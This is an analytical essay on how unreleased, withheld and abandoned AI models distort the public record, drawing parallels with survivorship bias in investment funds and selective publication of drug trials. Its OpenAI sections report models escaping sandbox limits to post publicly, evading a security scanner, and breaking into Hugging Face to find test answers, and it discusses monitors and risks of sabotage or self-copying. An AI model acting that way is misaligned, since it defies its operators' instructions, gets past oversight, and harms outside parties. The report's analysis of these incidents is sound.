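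Abandoned models are the hardest to study because developers rarely have a reason to mention them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names four unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned of during its 2026 review of the company. Three finished training between July and October 2026. The fourth, "Unreleased 2022", is four years old, and readers can't tell from the name whether Anthropic withheld it because it was too strong or abandoned it because it was too weak. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Many were probably minor variants, and outsiders can't tell how many xAI had abandoned.

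The table shows how leaving out each group shifts what outsiders believe.

| Models left out | Capability | Risk | Success rate of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models not yet released | Too low | Too low, because staff may already be using them | Little effect |
| Models withheld as dangerous or misbehaving | Too low | Too low, especially for the worst case | Too high, if success includes good behavior |
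| Models abandoned as failures | Too high for a typical training run | Either way, depending on how they failed | Too high |

Suppose a developer starts 20 large training runs. Eight produce models that it releases, two produce stronger models that it hasn't released yet, two produce capable models that it withholds because they misbehave, and eight fail. Outsiders see only the eight released models, so they can't tell that eight runs failed or that two of the 12 capable models misbehaved badly enough to be withheld. They would also underestimate how much training progress requires, since the developer needed 2.5 runs for every model it released.

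A model can move from one group to another. In 2026, the public first heard of one OpenAI model as a success awaiting release, and later heard that the company had temporarily withdrawn it from its own staff. The table gives the main dates for that model and two others.

| Model | First internal use | First public disclosure | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By about May 11 | May, through a mathematical result; misbehavior disclosed July 20 | Still internal on July 20 |
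| OpenAI's "Internal Model 1" | Training began in May or June | July 21 | OpenAI never intended to release it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | Leak in late March; system card on April 7 | April 7, to selected organizations only |

### OpenAI's mathematics model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had publicized an unreleased model's results before. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist said an internal model had probably solved at least five of the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, after first claiming six.

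OpenAI had designed the Erdős model to work alone for very long periods. On July 20, the company disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that this persistence had also caused trouble. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. But the benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so the model got around its sandbox restrictions and posted there. In another case, it worked around a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

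OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior. The company stopped internal use of the model, built new tests from the incidents, changed the training and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. It then restored limited access several weeks before it publicly disclosed the pause in its July post.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts the GitHub incident at least ten weeks before its disclosure, or no later than about May 11. If that is right, it happened before OpenAI announced the mathematical result. OpenAI writes that it quickly closed the submission, so it knew about the posting early. For about two months, outsiders had reason to revise their view of the capabilities of OpenAI's best model, but not of its behavior.

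The omission was not necessarily concealment. Staff may not have seen the incident as part of a pattern by May, and OpenAI later published unflattering details it could have withheld. Roon, the OpenAI employee who had explained the o1 card, argued that the company's decision to take down a popular internal system, even though this hurt its own research, was a good sign for safety.

Even so, the disclosure contains much less than a system card would. OpenAI reports that when it replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. The disclosure gives no rates, so readers can't tell how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes.

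The GitHub post also affected the record of a released model. The benchmark is a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and other participants saw the submission before OpenAI closed it and used its method. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the contest. Opus 4.7 credited the source, but someone who saw only its score would have attributed the improvement to Opus 4.7 rather than to the unreleased OpenAI model that discovered it.

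### The Hugging Face intrusion

A day after that post, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. Models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. On July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems.

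The July 21 statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could easily have taken the pre-release model to be OpenAI's next product. A week later, OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that it had deactivated the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

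OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It named the prototype Internal Model 1, described it as similar in scale to Sol, and identified it as the main driver of the intrusion. It also disclosed that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realize how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release while it reviewed its safety practices.

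METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period covers most of the intrusion but not the warning signs in May and June, which the public knows about mainly from OpenAI's own account.

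The evidence suggests poor communication inside OpenAI more than an attempt to hide the model. The company disclosed its role two days after its monitoring detected unusual activity. But if the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the public might not have heard of Internal Model 1, because OpenAI was never going to release it and so would not have published a system card for it.

Public information about unreleased models is a selected sample. Developers announce a model's successes when they choose to, and its failures are hardest to keep private when they harm someone outside the company. These cases are a poor guide to how the model usually performs or behaves.

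### A full card for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview avoids much of this problem. It was the company's first card for a model without a general release, and it covers the same subjects as a card for a commercial product. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos Preview was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether.

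Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave the model only to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic still published the evaluation results because it wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing later models for general use.

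Anthropic may also have withheld Claude Mythos partly because of cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft announcements that were among nearly 3,000 internal documents exposed by a misconfigured website in late March. In the drafts, Anthropic called the model very expensive to run and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. It also warned at length about hacking, so its stated reason for withholding the model was not an afterthought. An outsider who assumed that every withheld model was dangerous would misjudge one withheld only because of its cost.

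The public first learned of the model from the leak, about a month after staff began using it. Until the card appeared, the most capable model in Anthropic's latest risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. Staff therefore worked for six weeks with a model that Anthropic considered significantly more capable than any whose risks it had publicly assessed.

R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compares the new model's scores with those of the leading released models, which gives an idea of what a record limited to released models would have left out. On SWE-bench Pro, a difficult software engineering test, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and the best released model scored 57.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the scores were 56.8% and 44.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were 94.5% and 94.3%. The GPQA Diamond gap is small partly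 because the released models were already close to the maximum, so a record based on older tests might not have shown the advance even if it had included Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can't easily check a card for a model they can't use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for any of its hacking tests and didn't compare the model with standard tools for finding flaws in code. If the model had been released, an independent tester could have supplied both within days. Anthropic's partners could test Mythos Preview, but the public had to rely on what Anthropic and a few outside groups chose to publish.

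### How far the public record lags

When a measured ability grows at a steady rate, a delay in reporting translates directly into an underestimate. If the ability doubles every d days and the public record is L days behind, then:

true frontier / publicly known frontier = 2^(L/d)

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The estimate based only on models since 2024 was 89 days.

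L has three possible values for Mythos Preview, all counted from February 24, when staff began using it. Anthropic published the card 42 days later. METR added an early version of the model to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, after 73 days. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public after 105 days, on June 9.

| Public source of information | Lag | Understatement if ability doubles every 131 days | Understatement if it doubles every 89 days |
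|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 42 days | 1.25 times | 1.39 times |
| METR's chart | 73 days | 1.47 times | 1.77 times |
| General release | 105 days | 1.74 times | 2.27 times |

If the best released model could handle tasks that take a person eight hours, someone who relied only on releases would not know about a model that could handle tasks of about 14 to 18 hours. Anthropic's card closed more than half of that gap in calendar time. The 14-to-18-hour estimate is approximate, because the confidence interval for the slower doubling time alone gives a factor of 1.6 to 2.0 over the 105-day lag. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

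The formula assumes smooth growth, but capabilities rise in jumps as new models arrive. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the post reads the scores off a graph by eye. If they are roughly right, the public record was about six months of ordinary progress behind just before the card appeared, although the model had been in internal use for only six weeks.

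A constant lag makes the frontier look lower but doesn't change its apparent rate of growth, since every point on the curve is late by the same amount. If the lag is growing, progress also looks slower than it is. For example, if the true doubling time is 89 days and the lag increases from 42 to 105 days over a year, the released models will appear to double in ability every 108 days.

Some evidence suggests that leaving out internal models has had this effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated in its Claude Haiku 5.5 card that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, while METR's later estimate, which included unreleased models, was 1.9. The difference is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the omission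 mattered more for the shape of the trend. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed, but the newer internal models ruled this out.

Readers can also make the opposite error and underestimate the gap between released and internal models. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that as progress speeds up, a lag of the same length hides a larger difference in ability. Someone who knew that releases usually trail internal models by three months would underestimate the gap if they assumed that three months still brought only as much progress as in 2024.

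METR's chart omits even some important public releases. METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and the group trusts the result, but its capacity is limited, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still missing after the May 2026 update.

### Whether developers should report models before release

Developers have good reasons to report only on the models they release. Customers need to know about the model they are using, and a card for a different model does little to help them decide whether to trust theirs. Developers also train many experimental versions, and a 200-page document on each would make the important results hard to find.

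Unfinished models can also give a false impression of the eventual product. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A customer who judged ChatGPT by the unprotected model's behavior would have greatly overestimated the danger. But OpenAI was running models without those protections on its own network, so the higher rate was the relevant one for judging the risk from its research.

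Disclosure can help competitors and thieves, too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's 2026 report in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign government trying to reach the frontier would need to steal a company's newest internal model, and announcing that such a model exists could attract attempts to steal it.

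This argument is much stronger for methods than for evaluation results. McCandlish was defending the decision to withhold information about what was driving Anthropic's speed-up, which a rival could use. A rival can't build a model from that model's biology test score or a description of its misbehavior, although the score does show what is possible. Anthropic published both kinds of result for Mythos Preview without explaining how to train the model.

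The main objection to reporting only on released models is that a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which needs strict security while it is still in the laboratory, than like a car or a toy. It compares pre-release tests to car crash tests and toy safety tests, which make sense when a product mainly endangers the people who buy it.

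METR describes three ways that an unreleased model could harm the public. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. The risk of theft lasts longest, because a company can stop using a model in a day, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as it keeps them.

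METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary, that openness sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model secret offers some protection. It wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and to disclose how they manage the risks, but it doesn't ask them to publish everything.

The events of 2026 strongly support the part of METR's argument about unintended behavior. OpenAI's models damaged another company during testing, before any decision about release, and the model mainly responsible was never going to be released publicly. The evidence is weaker for the other two dangers, loss of model weights and deliberate misuse by employees. The xAI leak exposed access to internal models, which is less serious than losing the weights, and none of the three cases involved deliberate misuse by an employee.

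Anthropic now accepts the general point. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have had to write a report on Mythos Preview in February instead of April.

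Patel goes further and argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help build its successor. In Patel's view, a developer must solve every problem that prevents public release, and some harder ones, before it can safely let a model do AI research. This is persuasive when the worry is that the model will deceive its overseers, since it would have more to sabotage inside the company than outside. It is less persuasive when the worry is misuse. Anthropic could reasonably trust its staff with a model it would not sell, because they are much less likely than an anonymous customer to use Mythos Preview for hacking.

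Both kinds of worry can lead developers to keep models internal for longer. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed whether to stop releasing their most advanced models altogether. If the companies stopped and internal progress continued at the rates METR measured, after one year a record based on releases would understate the frontier by a factor of about 7 at the slower rate or about 17 at the faster one.

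## What finance has measured, and the rules it adopted

Outsiders have no full list of the models AI companies have trained, so they can only guess how much the missing ones distort the record. Financial researchers once had the same problem with investment funds, but they recovered most of the missing records and measured the error. They mainly studied mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in shares or bonds. The companies that run them, called fund families, usually offer many funds and advertise their past returns.

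### How closed funds leave the record

A fund family can end a weak fund by selling its assets and returning the money, or by merging it into a healthier fund. After a merger, the weak fund's track record disappears, as Wiles (1993) pointed out in *Laggards Fall in a Kind of Financial Darwinism*. Data firms such as Lipper and Morningstar made this worse by traditionally discarding the records of dead funds, according to *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns*. One Morningstar product gave returns back to 1976, but only for funds that were still open.

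Averages for past years rose as closed funds were dropped from the data. In 1987, Lipper's figures showed that 568 US stock funds had returned an average of 13.39% in 1986. Ten years later, its average for 1986 was 14.65%. *Dead-and-Buried Funds Would Alter 'Averages'*, a Wall Street Journal article by Damato (1997), explains that the new figure covered only the 434 funds still in business. If Lipper changed nothing else, the 134 missing funds had returned an average of about 9.3%. Both averages were correct for the funds they covered, but only the original one described what investors in 1986 had earned.

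*Returns from Investing in Equity Mutual Funds 1971 to 1991* (Malkiel, 1995) used data on every stock fund that existed in each year. From 1982 to 1991, funds that lasted the whole decade gained an average of 17.09% a year, while the average for all funds was 15.69%. Counting only the survivors overstated returns by 1.4 percentage points a year. It also made funds appear to trail the S&P 500, an index of large US companies that gained 17.52% a year, by about 0.4 points instead of 1.8.

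Other estimates are lower. Brown and Goetzmann (1995), in *Performance Persistence*, put the bias at 0.8 points a year in a ten-year sample. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and used the terms of each merger to work out what investors received. With a common adjustment for risk, they found a bias of 0.7 to 0.9 points. Malkiel's figure is probably higher partly because he counted only funds that lasted the full ten years as survivors, which also excluded funds that opened during the decade.

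Damato also reports evidence of a much smaller bias. Morningstar's early results suggested that restoring dead funds would not change the average for the previous decade. John Bogle, chairman of the index-fund company Vanguard, roughly estimated the bias at 0.3 points for that decade and just under one point for the 15 years to 1992. Bogle's low estimate is worth taking seriously because he and Malkiel, who sat on Vanguard's board, both had an interest in making ordinary funds look bad. Bogle thought the bias would be larger after a long market decline, when more funds close.

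A more recent estimate falls in the middle of this range. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* covers 4,102 US stock funds from 1991 to 2020, of which 2,545 had closed. It measures alpha, the return left over after accounting for the kinds of risk a fund took. The median alpha was −0.84% a year among survivors and −1.44% among all funds, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Dimensional sells funds that compete with the ones it studied, but its estimate is close to those of the academic researchers.

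Studying only the surviving funds would have misstated alpha by 0.6 points for a typical fund and by more than nine points for a fund at the 1st percentile, where 99% of funds did better. Alpha at that percentile was about −5% a year among survivors and −15% among all funds. The same pattern appeared in the earlier example of risky AI models missing from the record.

Survivorship bias can distort comparisons as well as averages. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) found that data on surviving funds made high expenses look less harmful than they were, probably because an expensive fund needs better investments to stay open. These errors often reversed the conclusion a researcher would draw. Similarly, if AI developers withhold capable models that misbehave, the released models will show a weaker link between capability and misbehavior than exists across all models.

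### Why the bias grows over time

*Mutual Fund Survivorship*, a later version of that study by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, measured how the bias depends on the length of the record. The team collected returns for 2,071 US stock funds that operated between 1962 and 1995, including 725 that had closed. It then compared the survivors with the full set in every sample a researcher could have assembled during those years, such as a five-year sample ending in 1972. The table shows returns relative to the average for funds of the same type.

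| Length of sample | Survivors only | All funds | Bias per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 points |
| 5 years | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.37 points |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 points |
| 15 years | 0.93% | 0.08% | 0.85 points |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06 points |

Beyond 15 years, the bias levels off at about one percentage point a year. Over 15 years, an error of that size compounds to about 16% of an investor's final balance. The short-sample figures are less certain, since Carhart's draft put the one-year bias at 0.17 points. All the estimates may be slightly low because the team couldn't find any returns for 53 of the closed funds.

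The bias grows because families usually close a fund after several bad years rather than one. Suppose a family closes any fund whose returns over the last two years add up to less than some minimum. A fund's 1990 return then counts toward two decisions, one at the end of 1990 and one at the end of 1991. If that return was poor, the fund needed better returns in both 1989 and 1991 to survive. The survivors' 1990 returns are therefore unusually good.

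Returns from the last year of the sample have counted toward only one decision, so they are less inflated than earlier returns. A one-year sample contains only these last-year returns. In a 20-year sample, nearly all the returns have counted toward two decisions, and the final year has little effect on the average.

Carhart and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated funds, about 3.5% of which closed each year. When one bad year was enough to close a fund, the bias was 0.40 points a year regardless of sample length. When closure depended on ten years of returns, the bias rose from 0.14 points a year in a one-year sample to 0.73 in a 30-year sample.

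AI developers may also abandon a line of models only after several disappointing results. If so, a history of their releases over many years would overstate their success more than one year's releases would.

### Incubated funds

Survivorship bias in these studies comes from funds that the public could once buy. Fund families can also select among funds before the public can buy them, much as developers selected among private variants they tested on Chatbot Arena. In fund incubation, a family starts several small funds with its own money, runs them privately, then opens some to investors and closes the rest. It can advertise an open fund's record from the private period without mentioning the closed funds.

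*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds outperformed other funds by 3.5% a year during incubation, after adjusting for risk. They also attracted more money once they opened to the public. Their higher returns then disappeared, so the record that had attracted investors didn't predict later returns.

*Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, a Darden School of Business article about this research, reports that the study covered 1996 to 2005 and that fund families had incubated almost a quarter of new funds. Including the incubation records overstated average risk-adjusted returns by 0.84 points, which is roughly what one would expect if a quarter of funds each had a 3.5-point advantage that didn't last.

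Evans found that researchers can remove the bias by dropping either the returns from a fund's early life or those from before it received its ticker, the trading symbol it gets when it opens to the public. Neither method requires knowing how many funds the family had tried. Excluding very small funds didn't remove the bias, although other researchers have relied on a minimum size for this purpose.

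*Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) had already studied incubated funds that never opened. US funds had to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial regulator, even while they were closed to the public. The paper used these filings to help identify 55 incubated funds that fund families had closed and 172 that they had opened. The opened funds' total returns had been over 13 percentage points a year higher, but after adjusting for risk, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Families apparently chose the funds whose returns would look best in an advertisement, without checking whether the managers had taken more risk or invested in a rising market.

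The 2009 study also has a survivorship problem. Evans looked for closed funds only in families that had opened at least one incubated fund, so the study would have missed any family that had closed all of its incubated funds, and it probably undercounted failures.

Families in this sample opened about three-quarters of the funds they had incubated, whereas incubation is commonly described as starting many funds and keeping one or two. Even this mild selection can create a large advantage. If funds differ only by luck, keeping the best three-quarters raises the average return by about 0.4 standard deviations. An advantage of 3.5 points would then require a standard deviation of about 8.5 points a year, which is quite possible for small, concentrated funds.

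Fund families can make a spectacular return more likely by taking more risk, even though this doesn't improve the average return. An incubated fund uses the family's money and has no outside investors to upset, so its manager can bet heavily on a few shares. An AI developer could likewise raise its best score by trying variants that differ more from one another, even if they are no better on average.

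Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, also found less selection than the usual account suggests. Among 3,610 US stock funds from 1999 to 2014, they identified 817 that had been incubated. Of these, 354 (43%) had done worse than the average fund of their type before they opened. Families were more likely to open a weak fund if it had relatively low risk or if investors were putting a lot of money into funds of its type.

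Families also opened strong funds sooner and kept weak ones in incubation longer. Shirley and Stark suggest that they wanted to use a good record before it fell back toward the average. A family that incubated only one fund could therefore still inflate its record by choosing when to end the incubation. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide which round of testing is the last. They may also release a variant that didn't score highest, because it costs less to run or is ready in time for a launch.

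### The Van Kampen Growth Fund

A fund's private record may not last because it came from luck, or because the sponsor gave the fund favorable investments. *New Equity Funds* (Arteaga, Ciccotello and Grant, 1998) describes how sponsors could do this for new funds. The SEC's order *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* (1999) shows how it worked in an incubated fund that the agency investigated.

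The Van Kampen Growth Fund began in December 1995 with money from Van Kampen and people connected to it. For most of 1996 it held only $200,000 to $380,000. It returned 61.99% that year, 20 percentage points more than the next-best fund in its category. More than half of that return came from 31 "hot" initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public and the price jumps right away.

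The fund bought only 100 to 400 shares in each offering, but it was so small that these purchases mattered. A $60,000 profit adds 30 percentage points to the return of a $200,000 fund and about 0.05 to that of a $110 million fund. When the fund opened to the public in February 1997, it raised about $109 million in six weeks. It grew from 14 shareholders to 14,883.

In January, Alan Sachtleben, the company's chief investment officer for shares, had ordered a study of the offerings' effect. The study attributed about a third of the return to them, which was too low because it assumed that the fund had paid the higher market price after each offering. Sachtleben didn't mention the study when he gave a presentation to the fund's trustees two or three days after its date. The trustees approved opening the fund to the public. The fund's advertising gave the 61.99% return without explaining where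 it had come from.

The SEC fined the company $100,000 and Sachtleben $25,000, and both settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings. An SEC official called the action the first of its kind. The evidence of intent is stronger here than in most of the AI cases, because Sachtleben knew about the study and that the advertising would use the return.

Van Kampen's fund earned 61.99%, but it couldn't repeat that performance at the size investors were buying. The SEC objected that the company had hidden the source of the return. It didn't object to incubation itself or require the company to report any other funds it had tried. The closest AI comparison is therefore OpenAI's December 2024 scores for o3, which came from a system with more computing power than customers later received.

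### Added histories and simulated returns

Hedge funds, which mostly serve wealthy people and institutions, have had even more freedom to choose what they report. *Hedge Funds The Living and the Dead* (Liang, 2010) notes that funds report to databases voluntarily, and that studies using different databases have found different amounts of survivorship bias. A manager can run a fund privately, wait for good results, then join a database and add the earlier returns. Researchers call this backfilling, or "instant history".

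Suppose 100 hedge funds have a true average return of 6%, and their first-year results have a standard deviation of 10 points. If only the better half join a database and backfill that year, the database will show an average first-year return of about 14%. In later years these funds will average 6%, so they will appear to get worse as they age. As with incubation, researchers can avoid the error by counting only the returns a fund earned after it joined.

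Voluntary reporting can also leave out the best funds. A manager whose fund already has all the money it can use has little reason to advertise it. A hedge fund database could therefore be missing both failed funds and the most successful ones, and the public record of AI models could have similar gaps.

In 1997, regulators were letting some new mutual funds report returns from when they were private partnerships. Don Phillips, Morningstar's president, called the result "creation bias", because companies would include those returns only if they were good. Michael Lipper, president of Lipper, told Damato that this was a much bigger problem than survivorship bias. Lipper's firm planned to keep such returns out of its standard database, while Morningstar expected to include them, labeled as hypothetical.

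A manager can choose among far more candidates when returns are simulated. In a backtest, the manager applies a trading strategy to old prices and calculates what it would have earned. No fund has to exist, and a computer can test thousands of strategies in a day. Suppose a manager tests 1,000 unrelated, worthless strategies on five years of prices, and luck typically moves each strategy's annual return by 10 percentage points. By the earlier best-of-N formula, the best strategy will appear to earn about 14% a year, even though its expected return on new prices is zero.

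This example is extreme because it assumes that no strategy has any merit, but it shows why live returns are much better evidence than simulated ones. Once a manager has published a strategy, investors can test it against later prices, which couldn't have influenced the manager's choice. A backtest is more like an AI system's score on the same questions the developer used to choose its prompts.

### A bias in the opposite direction

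Adding closed funds back to a database corrects the average return that investors received, but it can make managers look less skilled than they are. Linnainmaa (2010) explains why in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*. Funds close after poor results, which come partly from bad luck. An unlucky fund's average would probably have risen if the fund had stayed open, but closing ends its record at a low point. Lucky funds stay open, so their averages have time to fall toward the level their managers' skill would produce.

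Suppose, for example, that every manager has a true alpha of zero, and each year luck adds or subtracts 5 points with equal probability. Funds that lose in their first year close, and the others run for a second year. The closed funds average −5 points. The survivors average 2.5 points a year, because they gained 5 points in the first year and had an expected result of zero in the second. The average across all funds is −1.25 points, even though every manager's true alpha is zero.

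The error comes from giving each fund equal weight, however long it lasted. Counting each year of each fund's life equally gives the correct average, which is zero. An investor who split money equally among all the open funds every year would also have earned zero on average. The right method therefore depends on whether the question is about investors' returns or managers' ability.

In the 2010 draft, Linnainmaa estimated reverse survivorship bias at 0.76 to 0.85 points a year, nearly as large as ordinary survivorship bias. The published version gave lower estimates of 0.43 points by one method and 0.46 to 0.62 by another, according to Larocco (2013) in *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*. The direction of the bias seems well established, but its size depends on how researchers model the decision to close a fund.

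Results from abandoned AI models could mislead in the same way. If a developer stops a training run after a bad score, that score is partly bad luck, and the model might have improved with more training. A full list of abandoned models would correct the impression that training usually succeeds. But the average of their last scores would understate what the developer's methods could have achieved.

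### The rules and whether they work

The most successful remedy has been better databases. Dimensional considers Morningstar's fund records free of survivorship bias from January 1991, and researchers can also use a database from the Center for Research in Security Prices that includes funds that have closed. These records let researchers measure the bias. However, Evans noted that the Center's database listed private incubation as a known bias, because it could include the early returns of funds that later opened to the public but not of those that didn't.

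The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, applies a similar principle to managers' own reports in its voluntary code, the Global Investment Performance Standards. A firm that follows the code must group accounts with the same strategy into a "composite" and report the composite's return. When a client leaves, the firm must keep that account's past returns in the composite, up to the last full period in which it managed the money. The firm therefore can't improve its reported returns by dropping accounts that did badly.

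The code also forbids firms from joining simulated and actual returns in a single record. But only accounts that pay fees have to be in a composite. A fund that a firm runs with its own money might pay no fees, so the firm could follow the code and still leave out its failed incubated funds.

In December 2020, the SEC adopted a marketing rule that bars investment advisers from including or leaving out results in a way that isn't fair and balanced. Advisers who advertise the returns of portfolios similar to the one they are selling must generally include all such portfolios. They can omit some only if doing so does not make the advertised result materially higher. This test is useful because it lets advisers leave out irrelevant portfolios but not select only the best performers.

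The rule is stricter about hypothetical performance, which includes backtests. Advisers must have procedures to ensure that it is relevant to its audience, and must explain the assumptions and risks behind it. But the rule doesn't apply to advertisements for mutual funds, which fall under separate regulations, so it doesn't prevent the kind of incubation Evans studied.

*Star Creation*, a legal analysis of incubation, argued that the SEC should require more disclosure or ban the practice. Evans preferred to teach investors which measures to trust. Investors who learn about incubation can ignore a fund's early record. But education doesn't reveal how many funds a family closed, and most investors won't know that a fund was incubated unless the family discloses it.

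There is little evidence that the rules on advertising have changed what investors see. Shirley and Stark's data run from 1999, the year of the Van Kampen order, to 2014. Incubated funds made up 23% of their sample and had outperformed others by up to 3.41 points a year, almost the same advantage Evans had measured. The two studies overlap in time, so they can't rule out a gradual improvement, but one enforcement action didn't end the practice. Evans also found that some managers had moved their incubation to hedge funds and other private vehicles. Both mutual fund studies and Dimensional's end before advisers had to comply with the marketing rule, so they can't show whether it works.

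### Where the comparison with AI fails

Finance is a good guide to how selection biases a record, but its figures can't be applied directly to AI. The 3.5-point advantage of incubated funds disappeared after they opened, which suggests it came from luck and temporary help. The best of several AI variants, however, is often better than the others, and the shrinkage formula can estimate how much of its lead is real. A developer can also improve a model between a private test and its release. Discarding all private results, as Evans could safely do with incubation returns, would therefore lose real information about AI models.

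Funds are also easier than AI models to compare over time, because a fund produces a return every month, in the same units, for as long as it exists. AI benchmarks become outdated when models approach the maximum score, and models are soon replaced. Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5 with two newer versions within six months. By the time outsiders have collected a long record for one version, most customers may be using another.

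Outsiders could check an AI developer's claims much faster than investors can check a fund's, as long as the developer gives them access to the model and the test questions are really new. If luck moves a fund's return by 10 points a year, an investor would need about 33 years of returns for an advantage of 3.5 points to equal two standard errors. Researchers avoid this wait only by averaging over many funds. An independent tester can run 500 new questions on an AI model in a day and measure its score to within about two points.

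A fund family nearly always benefits from reporting a higher return, but an AI developer may benefit from reporting a lower score on a test of dangerous abilities. A rule aimed only at exaggerated performance would therefore miss an important part of the problem. Also, a closed fund stops investing, while a developer can keep using a model it has decided not to release.

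## What medicine and psychology learned from registering studies in advance

A drug company in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials it will use to seek approval before it knows the results. The FDA therefore has a nearly complete list of these trials, and comparing that list with the medical journals shows how much selective reporting changes the published evidence. Medicine and psychology have also tried to prevent this bias through preregistration, which means publicly recording what a study will test and how the researchers will judge the results before anyone knows them.

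### The antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles about the same trials. The study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. Each trial compared a drug with a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure chosen in advance.

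| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 94% appeared positive.

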